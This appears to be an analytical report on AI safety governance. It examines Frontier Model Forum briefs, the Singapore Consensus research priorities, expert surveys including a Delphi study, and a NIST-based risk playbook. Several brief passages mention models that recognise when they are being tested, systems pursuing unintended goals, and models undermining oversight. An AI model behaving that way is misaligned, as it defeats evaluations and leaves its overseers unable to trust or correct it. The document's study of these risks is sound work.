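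The origin of the scales is less clear. Anthropic had already published an early draft of a severity framework, which it was developing with partner companies. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. Amazon and Google DeepMind say they contributed, and Anthropic's head of public affairs thanks "security experts across member companies". If the Forum had included a sentence on the source of each scale, readers would know whether the companies arrived at the scales independently or adopted one member's proposal.

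### The 2024 brief on evaluations

The evaluation brief is now mainly of historical interest, but it is short enough to analyze in full. It contains six recommendations and cites no studies. The last column of the table lists a way researchers could test each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Support that the brief offers | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on domain expertise | Reasoning: people who misunderstand a risk will design a poor evaluation for it | Have independent specialists count the flaws in evaluations designed with and without experts |
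| Evaluate systems as well as models | Reasoning: added safeguards change how the product behaves | Put the same requests to the bare model and to the finished product |
| Consider evaluating marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools allow | Example: a search engine can also provide information on making explosives | Give one group of volunteers a search engine and another group the model as well |
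| Account for prompt sensitivity | A factual claim that small changes in wording can alter scores greatly, with two sample prompts | Repeat the evaluation with many wordings and report the spread |
| Evaluate both intended use and deliberate misuse | Reasoning: either evaluation alone misses some risks | Count the failures that only one of the two finds |
| Take a nuanced approach to transparency | Reasoning: openness allows checking, but also cheating and leaks into training data | Compare successive models on published and hidden questions |

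All six are sensible, and the advice on domain expertise hardly needs a trial. But the advice on prompts needs numbers. An evaluator with a limited budget has to know whether to test five wordings or five hundred, and the brief recommends only "multiple kinds of prompts". The Forum's member firms had presumably run such tests many times, and they could have published how much the scores varied without revealing any dangerous prompts, but the Forum shared only the conclusion.

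The brief calls these practices "best" on the observation that researchers and practitioners "have nonetheless started to align" on them. The Forum concedes that this basis is weak, since there was little scientific consensus to draw on, and it words the brief cautiously.

The list is also out of date. It doesn't cover agents that work through many steps, or models that recognise when someone is testing them, a problem the International AI Safety Report now treats as serious.

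### The 2025 report on thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) has a harder subject. It covers which dangers belong in a company's safety framework, and how the company decides that a model has become too dangerous. The Forum calls the report a survey of common approaches. According to the survey, frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

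1. **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds a danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.
2. **Severity and scale.** The harm could reach many people or cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies have no common numerical definition, but the report cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic.
3. **Credibility.** There is a believable route from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
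4. **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could come too fast for anyone to respond, or be impossible to undo.

A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent would probably meet all four. Ordinary phishing emails cause their victims real losses, but a model that writes them would not meet all four, because criminals already have other ways to write such emails, and banks and users have time to adapt. The company would deal with phishing under its general policies.

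Developers still need a lot of judgement to apply these features, especially credibility. The Forum admits that developers have limited evidence about how harm might occur, and that they must plan for new capabilities without becoming "overly speculative".

The Frontier Model Forum's consensus on autonomous behaviour shifted without a visible reason. In its components brief of November 2024, the Forum named biological and other mass-casualty weapons and cyber attacks as the risks that a framework should cover. It mentioned increasingly autonomous systems as a possible addition on which there was no broad consensus. Seven months later, a Forum report listed advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system that pursues goals its developers never intended, among the "current domains of consensus". The report cites no experiment as the reason for the change, and it calls these risks "entirely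 novel". It also notes that each member's framework covers at least two of the three domains, which would allow a member to leave out autonomy altogether. The companies may well have been right to add autonomy, but a panel following GRADE would have had to explain why.

The report then separates two decisions that public discussion often confuses. An enabling capability threshold is the point at which a model could help cause extreme harm if the company released it without extra safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". When a model crosses this threshold, the company must examine it more closely and usually add safeguards, but the model is not necessarily too dangerous to release. The company then uses an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

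A company can test for the enabling capability with exam questions or laboratory problems, but it has no comparable test for acceptability, as the members' criteria show. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. The report says the decision combines the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack, but it does not say how to combine them.

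### How small risks add up

Judging whether a risk is "low enough" also requires a baseline. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023, or a marginal one, which counts only the risk its model adds to the tools available on the day of release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the marginal approach may lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one.

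Suppose, for example, that in 2023 the chance of a catastrophic biological attack was 1% a year. Several companies then release eight models, one after another. Each raises the chance by 0.15 percentage points, and the increases add up. A marginal rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 points. A fixed rule allows a release only if the total stays at or below 1.5%.

| Release | Yearly chance if this and all earlier models go out | Marginal rule | Fixed rule |
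|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.15% | Allows | Allows |
| Third | 1.45% | Allows | Allows |
| Fourth | 1.60% | Allows | Forbids |
| Eighth | 2.20% | Allows | Forbids |

Even when every company follows the marginal rule, all eight models are released and the yearly chance more than doubles. If they all follow the fixed rule instead, releases stop after the third model and the chance stays at 1.45%.

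Suppose three models are out and a reckless company releases one with no safeguards, raising the chance from 1.45% to 2.45%. A careful company has a similar model with good safeguards. Because attackers already have the reckless company's model, the careful one would add only 0.02 percentage points. The fixed rule still forbids its release, and will forbid every later model that adds any risk until the world becomes safer for some other reason. The public gains very little from this, and customers go to the reckless company. The marginal rule lets the careful company compete, but it also lets one irresponsible release lower the standard for everyone.

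Real companies can't do this arithmetic. The Forum says estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from experts' judgement. A company that can't tell an increase of 0.15 points from one of 0.25 can't be sure it is obeying even the marginal rule.

The report describes each member's position in June 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all measured a model against what people could already do with existing tools. Only Anthropic used a fixed baseline, the year 2023, and only for its first assessment of a model before safeguards. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic also reserved the right to reconsider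 its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

The Forum describes the dangers of both baselines and calls the choice between them an open question, rather than treating the marginal baseline as best practice because it is more common. It also attributes each position to a named company, so readers can check it against that company's framework. These pages are a better model for other authors than the anonymous consensus in the shorter briefs.

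The report suggests one modest way forward, in which companies would commit to standards at least as strict as those currently prevailing in the industry and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare. This could stop companies from undercutting each other, but it would not stop risk creep, which could have happened in the example even if all eight companies had identical safeguards. To stop risk creep, somebody would have to keep a running total of risk measured against a fixed year and call the companies together when it passed an agreed limit. The Forum, which already runs an arrangement for sharing sensitive information among its members, would be an obvious candidate.

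Under the new jailbreak ratings, a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, according to Tom's Hardware. Those tools change, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. The ratings suit a team deciding which weakness to repair next, but they would mislead anyone using them to judge whether AI had become more dangerous over two years, unless the Forum also rescored old jailbreaks against the tools available on a fixed date.

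### Is common practice good enough?

Published criticism of the Forum concerns the companies' position more than particular recommendations. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats the Forum as a standard example of self-regulation, in which the participating companies set the standards and enforcement rests on "reputation, contract, and bilateral pressure". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Forum, but objects that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models, although it could lay the foundation for formal rules.

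Companies that draft their own guidance are tempted to recommend what they already do and leave out whatever would be expensive or delay a product. Outsiders can't show that this happened in a particular brief, because the Forum doesn't publish the proposals it rejected, but they can ask how good the existing practices are.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers, then calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best practice among them on every criterion. That company would get 54%, three times the current median, which implies a median of about 18%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the assessors chose the criteria, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

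A typical developer could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, so a body that collects the best practice from each firm is useful. But even a perfect collection would achieve only about half of what the assessors wanted. Guidance drafted entirely from existing practice can't recommend things that no company does yet, and these scores suggest that such things make up a lot of what is missing.

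The companies' defenders can reply that nobody else knows enough to write the guidance, and Thomas, despite his criticism, makes much of this case. Details of training data, training techniques and safety tests are either trade secrets or employees' know-how, and governments struggle to hire people who have that knowledge. Fagan told Confino that regulators "will always be behind" for the same reason. Some details are also dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn from a complete account of how a company tests whether its models help with bioweapons, and published test questions can end up in a later model's training data.

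This reply is strong on safeguards, unreleased models and failed experiments inside the companies, but weaker on the hazards themselves. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a grant from a fund set up by the Forum's founders and several philanthropists to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. The July 2026 brief cites RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and a UK government institute in its footnotes. Outsiders with money and access have evidently produced some of the evidence the Forum now relies on.

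The need for inside knowledge also justifies less than the Forum's current procedure. It is a reason to have company engineers in the room. It doesn't explain why readers can't learn how many outsiders were there with them, or whether two of the six firms disagreed. The danger of publishing test questions is a reason to withhold the questions, and the names of a brief's authors pose no comparable hazard. (Some employees might fear harassment, in which case the Forum could publish job titles.)

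Inside knowledge also has limits. An engineer may know better than anybody how often a filter fails, but whether society should accept that failure rate is a question about values, on which the engineer has no special authority and the employer has a financial interest. In the thresholds report, the Forum acknowledges that the final decision on acceptable risk needs public debate and "diverse stakeholder input".

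Other writers have proposed ways to use the companies' knowledge while limiting their control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the board, and capping the share of staff with an industry background. Thomas would turn the Forum into a body like FINRA, which writes binding rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Each company would keep a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and the supervising agency would have the final say on the rules. Both proposals assume powers that the Forum doesn't have, but a group writing voluntary guidance could limit its industry members and appoint independent directors without them.

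### What the Forum says it has achieved

The Forum's thresholds report traces the first frontier AI frameworks to Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023, about a year before the Forum's components brief. Anthropic and OpenAI are Forum members, but the Forum's own papers explained how to build on that earlier work. Meserole's claim in the annual report that the Forum played "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks" therefore describes those two members better than the Forum itself. Meserole also calls the Forum's series of technical reports the most comprehensive resource to date on putting such frameworks into practice. That may be true, but the annual report doesn't identify any company that changed a practice after reading one.

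The most favourable outside evidence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The Forum's six members took the top six places, with a mean score of 74.4%. According to the paper, the Forum wrote its technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

Membership may nevertheless have had little to do with the scores. The Forum admits only companies that can already document their safety work, so its members should do well even if they never read its papers. The Forum's six current members also had a head start, because they were all among the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023. The only other company in that group was the startup Inflection, so the effect of joining the Forum is almost impossible to separate from the effect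 of signing early.

The Forum could produce better evidence from its own interviews. Before it publishes a brief, it could ask each firm which of the recommended practices it already follows, then ask again a year later. It could report the totals without naming firms, for example that four of six test with several wordings, one tried it and stopped, and one never has. Readers would then know how common a "common practice" is, and they might learn the most from why one firm stopped.

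## Establishing what experts agree on: the Singapore Consensus and expert surveys

The Frontier Model Forum can report, at most, what six companies agree on. Guidance for the whole industry also needs support from academics, government institutes and developers in China. One way to seek that support is to revise a shared text until everyone involved accepts it, as participants did at two conferences in Singapore. Another is to survey experts individually and count their answers, which shows how many disagree but doesn't produce a shared text.

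### How the participants wrote the Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to settle priorities for AI safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight had prepared a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other lists of research problems, including lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Every participant received the draft and could comment in writing or in person. The draft went through several rounds of revision, and the resulting text is meant to contain "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

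Casper and Mindermann followed the same procedure for the 2026 edition, starting from the 2025 text. Participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May. The committee, now called the steering committee, had grown from eight members to fourteen. All the original members stayed on, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark. The new members included Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (a Singapore government agency) and Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director. No member listed any of the Forum's six companies as an employer, so Meserole was the committee's closest link to them.

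Neither edition's account of its process mentions a vote, specifies how much support counted as "broad consensus" or lists any remaining objections. Participants could tell the writers if they thought a priority was a mistake, but readers can't find out whether any of them objected.

The contributors listed at the front of the Singapore Consensus include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. All contributors speak "in their individual capacities", so none of these companies has endorsed the document. The people listed attended the conference and contributed, but they did not necessarily accept every line.

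The organisers had a result in mind before the first meeting. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page introducing the document, the text "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus". That aim left the organisers poorly placed to test whether consensus existed. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority go further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, presenting the document as a roadmap "ensuring that local systems are developed in accordance with international best practices", which it can't do because it is a list of unsolved research problems.

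### What the two editions contain

Tegmark and colleagues divided the field into three areas. Risk assessment covers research on how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify what a system should do, build the system and verify that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring and intervention once the system is in use. The last subsection on control covers research on helping society withstand AI failures.

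In 2026 that subsection became a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem and responses to incidents. Casper and Mindermann give the reason, which is that growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown prevention alone to be insufficient. They also name three priorities that the past year had made more urgent:

- **Misuse.** Cyber attacks and AI-generated sexual abuse material had increased steeply. New models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.
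- **Open-weight models.** Anyone can download and modify these models, and they were an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards.
- **Models that undermine oversight.** Some models can tell when someone is testing them. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so their staff may struggle to check the supervision itself.

Each priority comes with the developments that prompted it, which is more explanation than the Frontier Model Forum gave when it added autonomous behaviour to its own list of agreed risks. But metrology, the science of measurement, had its own section in 2025 and has none in 2026, and the summary of key updates doesn't mention the change. Readers can't tell whether the participants now value measurement less or the writers moved the material elsewhere.

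The companion report on AI agents, new in 2026, sets out ten principles in the order in which a company would need them.

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

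Traceable identity means people can find out which agent took an action, and for whom. Runtime assurance means checking the agent while it works, and legibility means people can follow what it is doing. Least privilege, one of the more familiar of the ten, means limiting the agent's access.

Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the evidence behind the principles varies "considerably in maturity", and that work on multi-agent systems is still at the research stage. Their summary nevertheless presents all ten principles as equally "foundational", so it doesn't help a manager who can implement only four this year decide which to choose. A panel using GRADE would have rated the certainty of the evidence for each.

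### Four surveys

Researchers have also surveyed experts individually. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023) asked what the leading AI companies should do. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024) asked which safety measures would work. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (*Expert Survey*, 2025) asked which research deserves funding, in a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) ran the largest of the four surveys, asking which risks are worst and who should deal with them.

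| | When | Who replied | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 51 of 92 invited (55%) | Agreement with 50 statements about company practice |
| Uuk and colleagues | 2024 | 76 of 303 (25%) | Effectiveness of 27 measures against four kinds of risk |
| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024–March 2025 | 53 of 515 (10%) | Importance and tractability of 105 research areas |
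| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 people, including 163 of 826 whose invitations could be tracked (20%) | Severity, vulnerability and responsibility for 24 risks |

The first two are now out of date, but later authors still cite them, and they show how much the wording of a question affects the answer.

Schuett and colleagues found little disagreement. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and risk assessments before release, each had 98% support. Respondents disagreed most with the proposal that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability, but only 16.2% opposed it.

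They suspect that the abstract wording contributed to this, and their results fit that suspicion. On a scale from −2 to 2, the statement that companies should put safety restrictions on their models averaged 1.8. Specific ways of restricting access scored lower, with 1.3 for releasing a model in stages and 1.2 for offering it only through an interface that the developer controls, although the second statement said only that companies should "consider" it.

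Company employees rated the 50 practices more favourably on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). But they were less favourable to the proposal that a company notify an appropriate state body before deploying a powerful model, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.5 among academics. This difference was not statistically significant in a sample of only 25 company employees and 13 academics, so a larger survey is needed to test whether it holds.

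Uuk and colleagues asked in more detail, having respondents rate each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. Reporting incidents and sharing security information was rated highest, with 70% to 91% of respondents agreeing that it would be effective, depending on the risk. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for outside audits before deployment.

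The survey's instructions limit how a company can use these percentages. Respondents had to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Voluntary incident reporting with no designated recipient does not meet those conditions. In GRADE's terms, the evidence is indirect because respondents considered a different intervention from the one a company can adopt.

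The respondents also included few people from industry. Based on the percentages that Uuk and colleagues report, about 6 of 52 people from industry replied (12%), compared with 30 of 103 from non-profit organisations (29%). Almost no respondents called any measure technically infeasible, but industry, which would have to build the measures, had the lowest response rate.

### Ranking research by importance and cost

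Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus ranks its research areas. O'Brien and colleagues noted this gap in the first edition and in other overviews of the field, so they asked respondents to rate two things about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

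Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance, 4.25 for tractability and a promise score of 21.25. However, only three people rated its importance. If a fourth had given it a 2, the average would have dropped to 4.25 and the score to 18.06, moving the area from first place to a tie for eighth. The result for detecting hidden capabilities, which scored 18.59, is more reliable because sixteen people rated that area and nearly all gave similar marks.

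Twenty-nine of the 105 areas received too few ratings to appear in the ranking, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Their absence reflects who answered the survey and should not be read as a low rank. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional".

### The Delphi method

An ordinary survey records each person's opinion only once. Some apparent disagreements are misunderstandings of the question, and some people would change their minds if they heard a good argument. A conference lets people exchange arguments, but junior people may defer to famous ones. The Delphi method tries to keep the exchange and remove the deference. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) defines it as a way to gather a structured panel's views through "multiple, anonymous, iterative rounds".

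Saeri and colleagues ran the survey in three rounds. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous explanations, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but may also have encouraged people to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

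The researchers also defined consensus for the questions about vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median (the middle answer), and more than 60% had to match it exactly. The Singapore documents contain no comparable definition.

The panel put the main responsibility for nearly all 24 risks on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Answers met the definition of consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

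To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. If organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical, affordable measures in place, it was still over 10% for five. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average without new measures, at 21.5% (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

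That interval describes how precisely the researchers know the average opinion of such experts, and it would shrink if they asked a thousand more. The chance of a catastrophe could still lie far outside it. Saeri and colleagues call the figures summaries of belief, and they warn that people who specialise in a danger tend to give higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournaments used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths, so their figures are not directly comparable with the survey's, but the gap is large enough to matter.

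The panel agreed far less about which risks to tackle first than about whether they were serious. When the researchers asked each expert to pick three top concerns from the 24 risks, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyber attacks, the most popular choice.

### How an agreed text can hide a split

Suppose 20 experts meet to write advice on open-weight models. Their first draft reads, "Developers should not publish the weights of a model that outperforms trained virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work." Half the experts object. They negotiate for an afternoon and change the draft to, "Developers should assess biological risks carefully before publishing a model's weights." Everyone accepts this version, and the organisers announce a consensus.

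A researcher then asks the same 20 people to rate both sentences anonymously, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She shows them the results and the reasons, and asks them to rate the first sentence again.

| Rating | Compromise sentence | Original rule, first round | Original rule, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
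| 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 4.65 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The compromise sentence easily meets Saeri and colleagues' definition of consensus. The original rule averaged 3.0 in the first round, which looks like indifference, but nobody chose 3. The experts had split into two camps, and reporting only the average would hide that split almost as much as the compromise sentence does.

The second round revealed a misunderstanding that neither the meeting nor a single survey would have uncovered. Four opponents had thought the rule would also stop developers from giving the weights to vetted researchers. They changed their ratings from 1 to 4 when they learned from the comments that it covered only publication. The other six still object because they think the benefits of open research are worth the risk. Now 14 of the 20 ratings (70%) lie within one point of the median of 4, well short of the required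 90%. Better definitions will not close the gap because the remaining dispute is about values.

A developer who reads only the compromise sentence could publish the weights of a dangerous model after an assessment and claim to have followed expert advice. Ten of the 20 experts would have objected strongly to this at the start, and 14 would have after the second round.

Something similar may have happened with a real priority. Casper and Mindermann say several research directions matter across every policy area, including hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing secrets. O'Brien and colleagues had asked about a closely related area, hardware-integrated monitoring and verification, and found it among the ten areas on which experts disagreed most. The seven ratings of its importance had a variance (a measure of spread around the average)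 of 1.95, close to the variance of 2 for answers spread evenly from 1 to 5. For detecting hidden capabilities, the variance was 0.38.

Seven people are too few to prove a split in the field, and opinion may have shifted in the year between the survey and the second conference. But the 2026 edition presents this priority in a way that gives funders no reason to ask whether experts might disagree about it.

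### What agreement proves

Support from 98% of experts may not mean that each one thought about the practice and reached the same sound conclusion. That is the simplest explanation, but there are reasons to be careful with it here, mostly to do with how people came to be in the sample.

Schuett and colleagues concede that their list of leading experts was probably biased towards people they knew. Saeri and colleagues accepted volunteers as well as invited experts, and note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. The respondents could still be right, but the percentages describe only the people who were asked and chose to answer.

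The questions also depended on earlier answers. Uuk and colleagues chose their 27 measures partly by whether experts had already recommended them for similar risks. Their sources for outside audits include the survey by Schuett and colleagues and the UK government's menu of practices. The strong support for audits in 2024 therefore partly reflects the support in 2023.

The documents also have contributors in common. At least ten named contributors to the Delphi study also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers, and Brian Tse, a member of its steering committee. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the Singapore drafts partly drew on, and sits on the committee that reviewed those drafts. A conclusion that appears in all three documents therefore does not have three separate confirmations.

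A little arithmetic shows how much this overlap could cost. Suppose that each expert's estimate of some risk misses the truth by an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates of *n* experts reduces the variance to 1/*n*, so 100 experts get it down to 0.01. Now suppose instead that the experts have read the same papers and share the same blind spots, so that any two errors have a correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then

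*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*.

With *r* = 0.5 and 100 experts, that comes to 0.505. Two fully independent experts would give 0.5, so the hundred experts in this example are slightly less informative than those two, and adding a thousand more would barely help. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI safety experts, but the formula shows why a writer looking for reliable advice should prefer a few people from another discipline to fifty more from the same conferences.

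Agreement can also rest on evidence that the reader hasn't seen. Engineers at several companies may all support a safeguard because each has watched a model fail without it. Researchers can find out by asking for reasons, as Uuk and colleagues did. Their respondents wrote about 120 pages of comments. Several supporters of incident reporting pointed to its success in aviation. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI companies would report their near misses as pilots do.

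Support for a proposal deserves somewhat more weight when it comes from people who stand to lose by it. Company employees in Schuett and colleagues' survey backed outside audits, which take up their employers' time and may delay a product. But their answers were anonymous and committed nobody to anything, so they are weaker evidence of what staff believe than a company's decision to pay for an audit.

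### Where nobody can run a trial

The case for consensus is still strong for some questions. Researchers can't measure the harm a dangerous model would cause by releasing it in half the world's countries and not the others. A company that has to decide this month whether to publish a model's weights can't wait for data on catastrophes, so it has to rely on somebody's judgement. Saeri and colleagues chose the Delphi method because data on many AI risks are scarce and the field changes quickly. Judgements collected by a stated procedure, with disagreements reported, are better than the unrecorded judgement of the executive in charge.

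Other questions can't be answered by trials. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disputes about who is vulnerable, which better data could in principle settle, from disputes about who should be responsible, which depend on values. A survey can show how a group divides on a question of values, but not that the group has the right to decide it. A panel with 79% of its members from Europe and North America is a weak basis for advice to the whole world.

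Sometimes agreement is useful in itself. Companies need a shared definition of "incident" to compare incidents, and which definition they choose matters less than that they all use it. Tegmark and colleagues give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information. A negotiated document serves this purpose better than a survey, because a text that American and Chinese researchers both helped write may make such cooperation easier even if it contains no new findings.

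Trials are impossible for fewer questions than people sometimes assume. Casper and Mindermann call for studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and for real-world trials of effects on mental health with a gradual rollout, "as in clinical trials". Where such studies are feasible, expert agreement is a good way to choose which to run first, but it is a poor substitute for running them.

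*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* already uses the experts' opinions as a standard, comparing the Delphi panel's ratings with US federal documents to show where official attention may lag behind expert concern. This comparison is possible because Saeri and colleagues published the ratings as numbers, along with the underlying data. Nobody could do the same with the Singapore principles, because there is no record of how strongly the participants supported each one.

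The organisers could easily supply that record at the next conference, since they already bring together more than 100 experts and have a finished draft to ask them about. An anonymous ballot on the ten principles, with space for objections, would show which ones participants regard as settled and which they merely tolerate. Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey took a median of 11 minutes to answer up to 50 statements, so a ballot on ten should take only a few minutes.

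## Building a playbook from a risk-management standard

A profile or playbook follows the headings of a risk-management standard, a general procedure that any organisation can use to find, measure and reduce its risks. This makes neglected subjects, such as how to withdraw a faulty model, harder to overlook than when experts at a conference write about whatever occurs to them. But the writer has to put something under every heading, even when nobody knows what works.

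### From a heading to an action

The usual starting point in the US is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards institute NIST published in January 2023 for organisations that build or use any kind of AI. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and assign responsibilities.
- **Map:** establish how people will use the system and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** assess those risks and track them.
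- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce, avoid or accept, and respond when something fails.

Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories that describe a desired result but not how to achieve it. NIST's separate Playbook suggests actions for every subcategory. Both the framework and the Playbook are voluntary. Version 1.0 of the framework was still current in April 2026, with a revision under way, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an unsigned reference page.

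The subcategory Manage 2.4 shows how general wording can become advice for a frontier developer.

1. Under Manage, NIST has a category on strategies to increase an AI system's benefits and limit its harms.
2. Within that category, Manage 2.4 calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for clear responsibility for using them.
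3. The Playbook suggests, among other actions, that organisations regularly review how serious an incident must be before they deactivate the system.
4. In the Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI, Barrett and colleagues advise developers who plan to publish a model's weights to release the model in stages first.

In the fourth step, Barrett and colleagues place the precaution before a model's weights are published, because that is the developer's last chance to act. A bank that finds a fault in its credit-scoring software can switch the software off, but a developer can't switch off copies of a model running on other people's machines. The developer might first offer the model through an interface it controls, and publish the weights only if no serious misuse appears. An outsider can see whether a developer did this, but not whether the first stage lasted long enough to reveal a problem.

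### The Berkeley profile and its test on released models

Version 1.1 of the profile appeared in January 2025. Six of its eight authors worked at the AI Security Initiative, a Berkeley research group, and the other two worked elsewhere in the university. None listed a frontier developer as an affiliation, so they were more independent than the Forum's staff but had no inside view of the companies. They partly made up for this by consulting others. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) report in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* that more than 100 people from industry, government, universities and civil society contributed to the first version.

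Barrett and colleagues say that they relied on published literature, industry practice, comments and "ultimately our own judgment". Their examples of industry practice include the possible misuses that OpenAI listed when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, and a licence for the open language model BLOOM that forbade several kinds of misuse. These examples show that developers can take such measures, but not that the list prevented any misuse or that anybody obeyed the licence. NIST supplied the headings, but some of the content, like the Forum's, comes from company practice.

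The profile is more than 80 pages long, excluding references, so Barrett and colleagues mark nine steps as high priority and treat them as the minimum. The table shortens the wording of these steps.

| Step | NIST heading |
|---|---|
| Go through the other steps again before each major decision to proceed | Manage 1.1 |
| Take on the risk work that your organisation is able, or best placed, to do | Govern 2.1 |
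| Set limits on the risk you will tolerate | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects | Map 1.1 |
| Work out whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Apply controls such as independent audits, gradual scaling and staged release | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
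| Report the risks to staff, customers, regulators and affected communities | Govern 4.2 |

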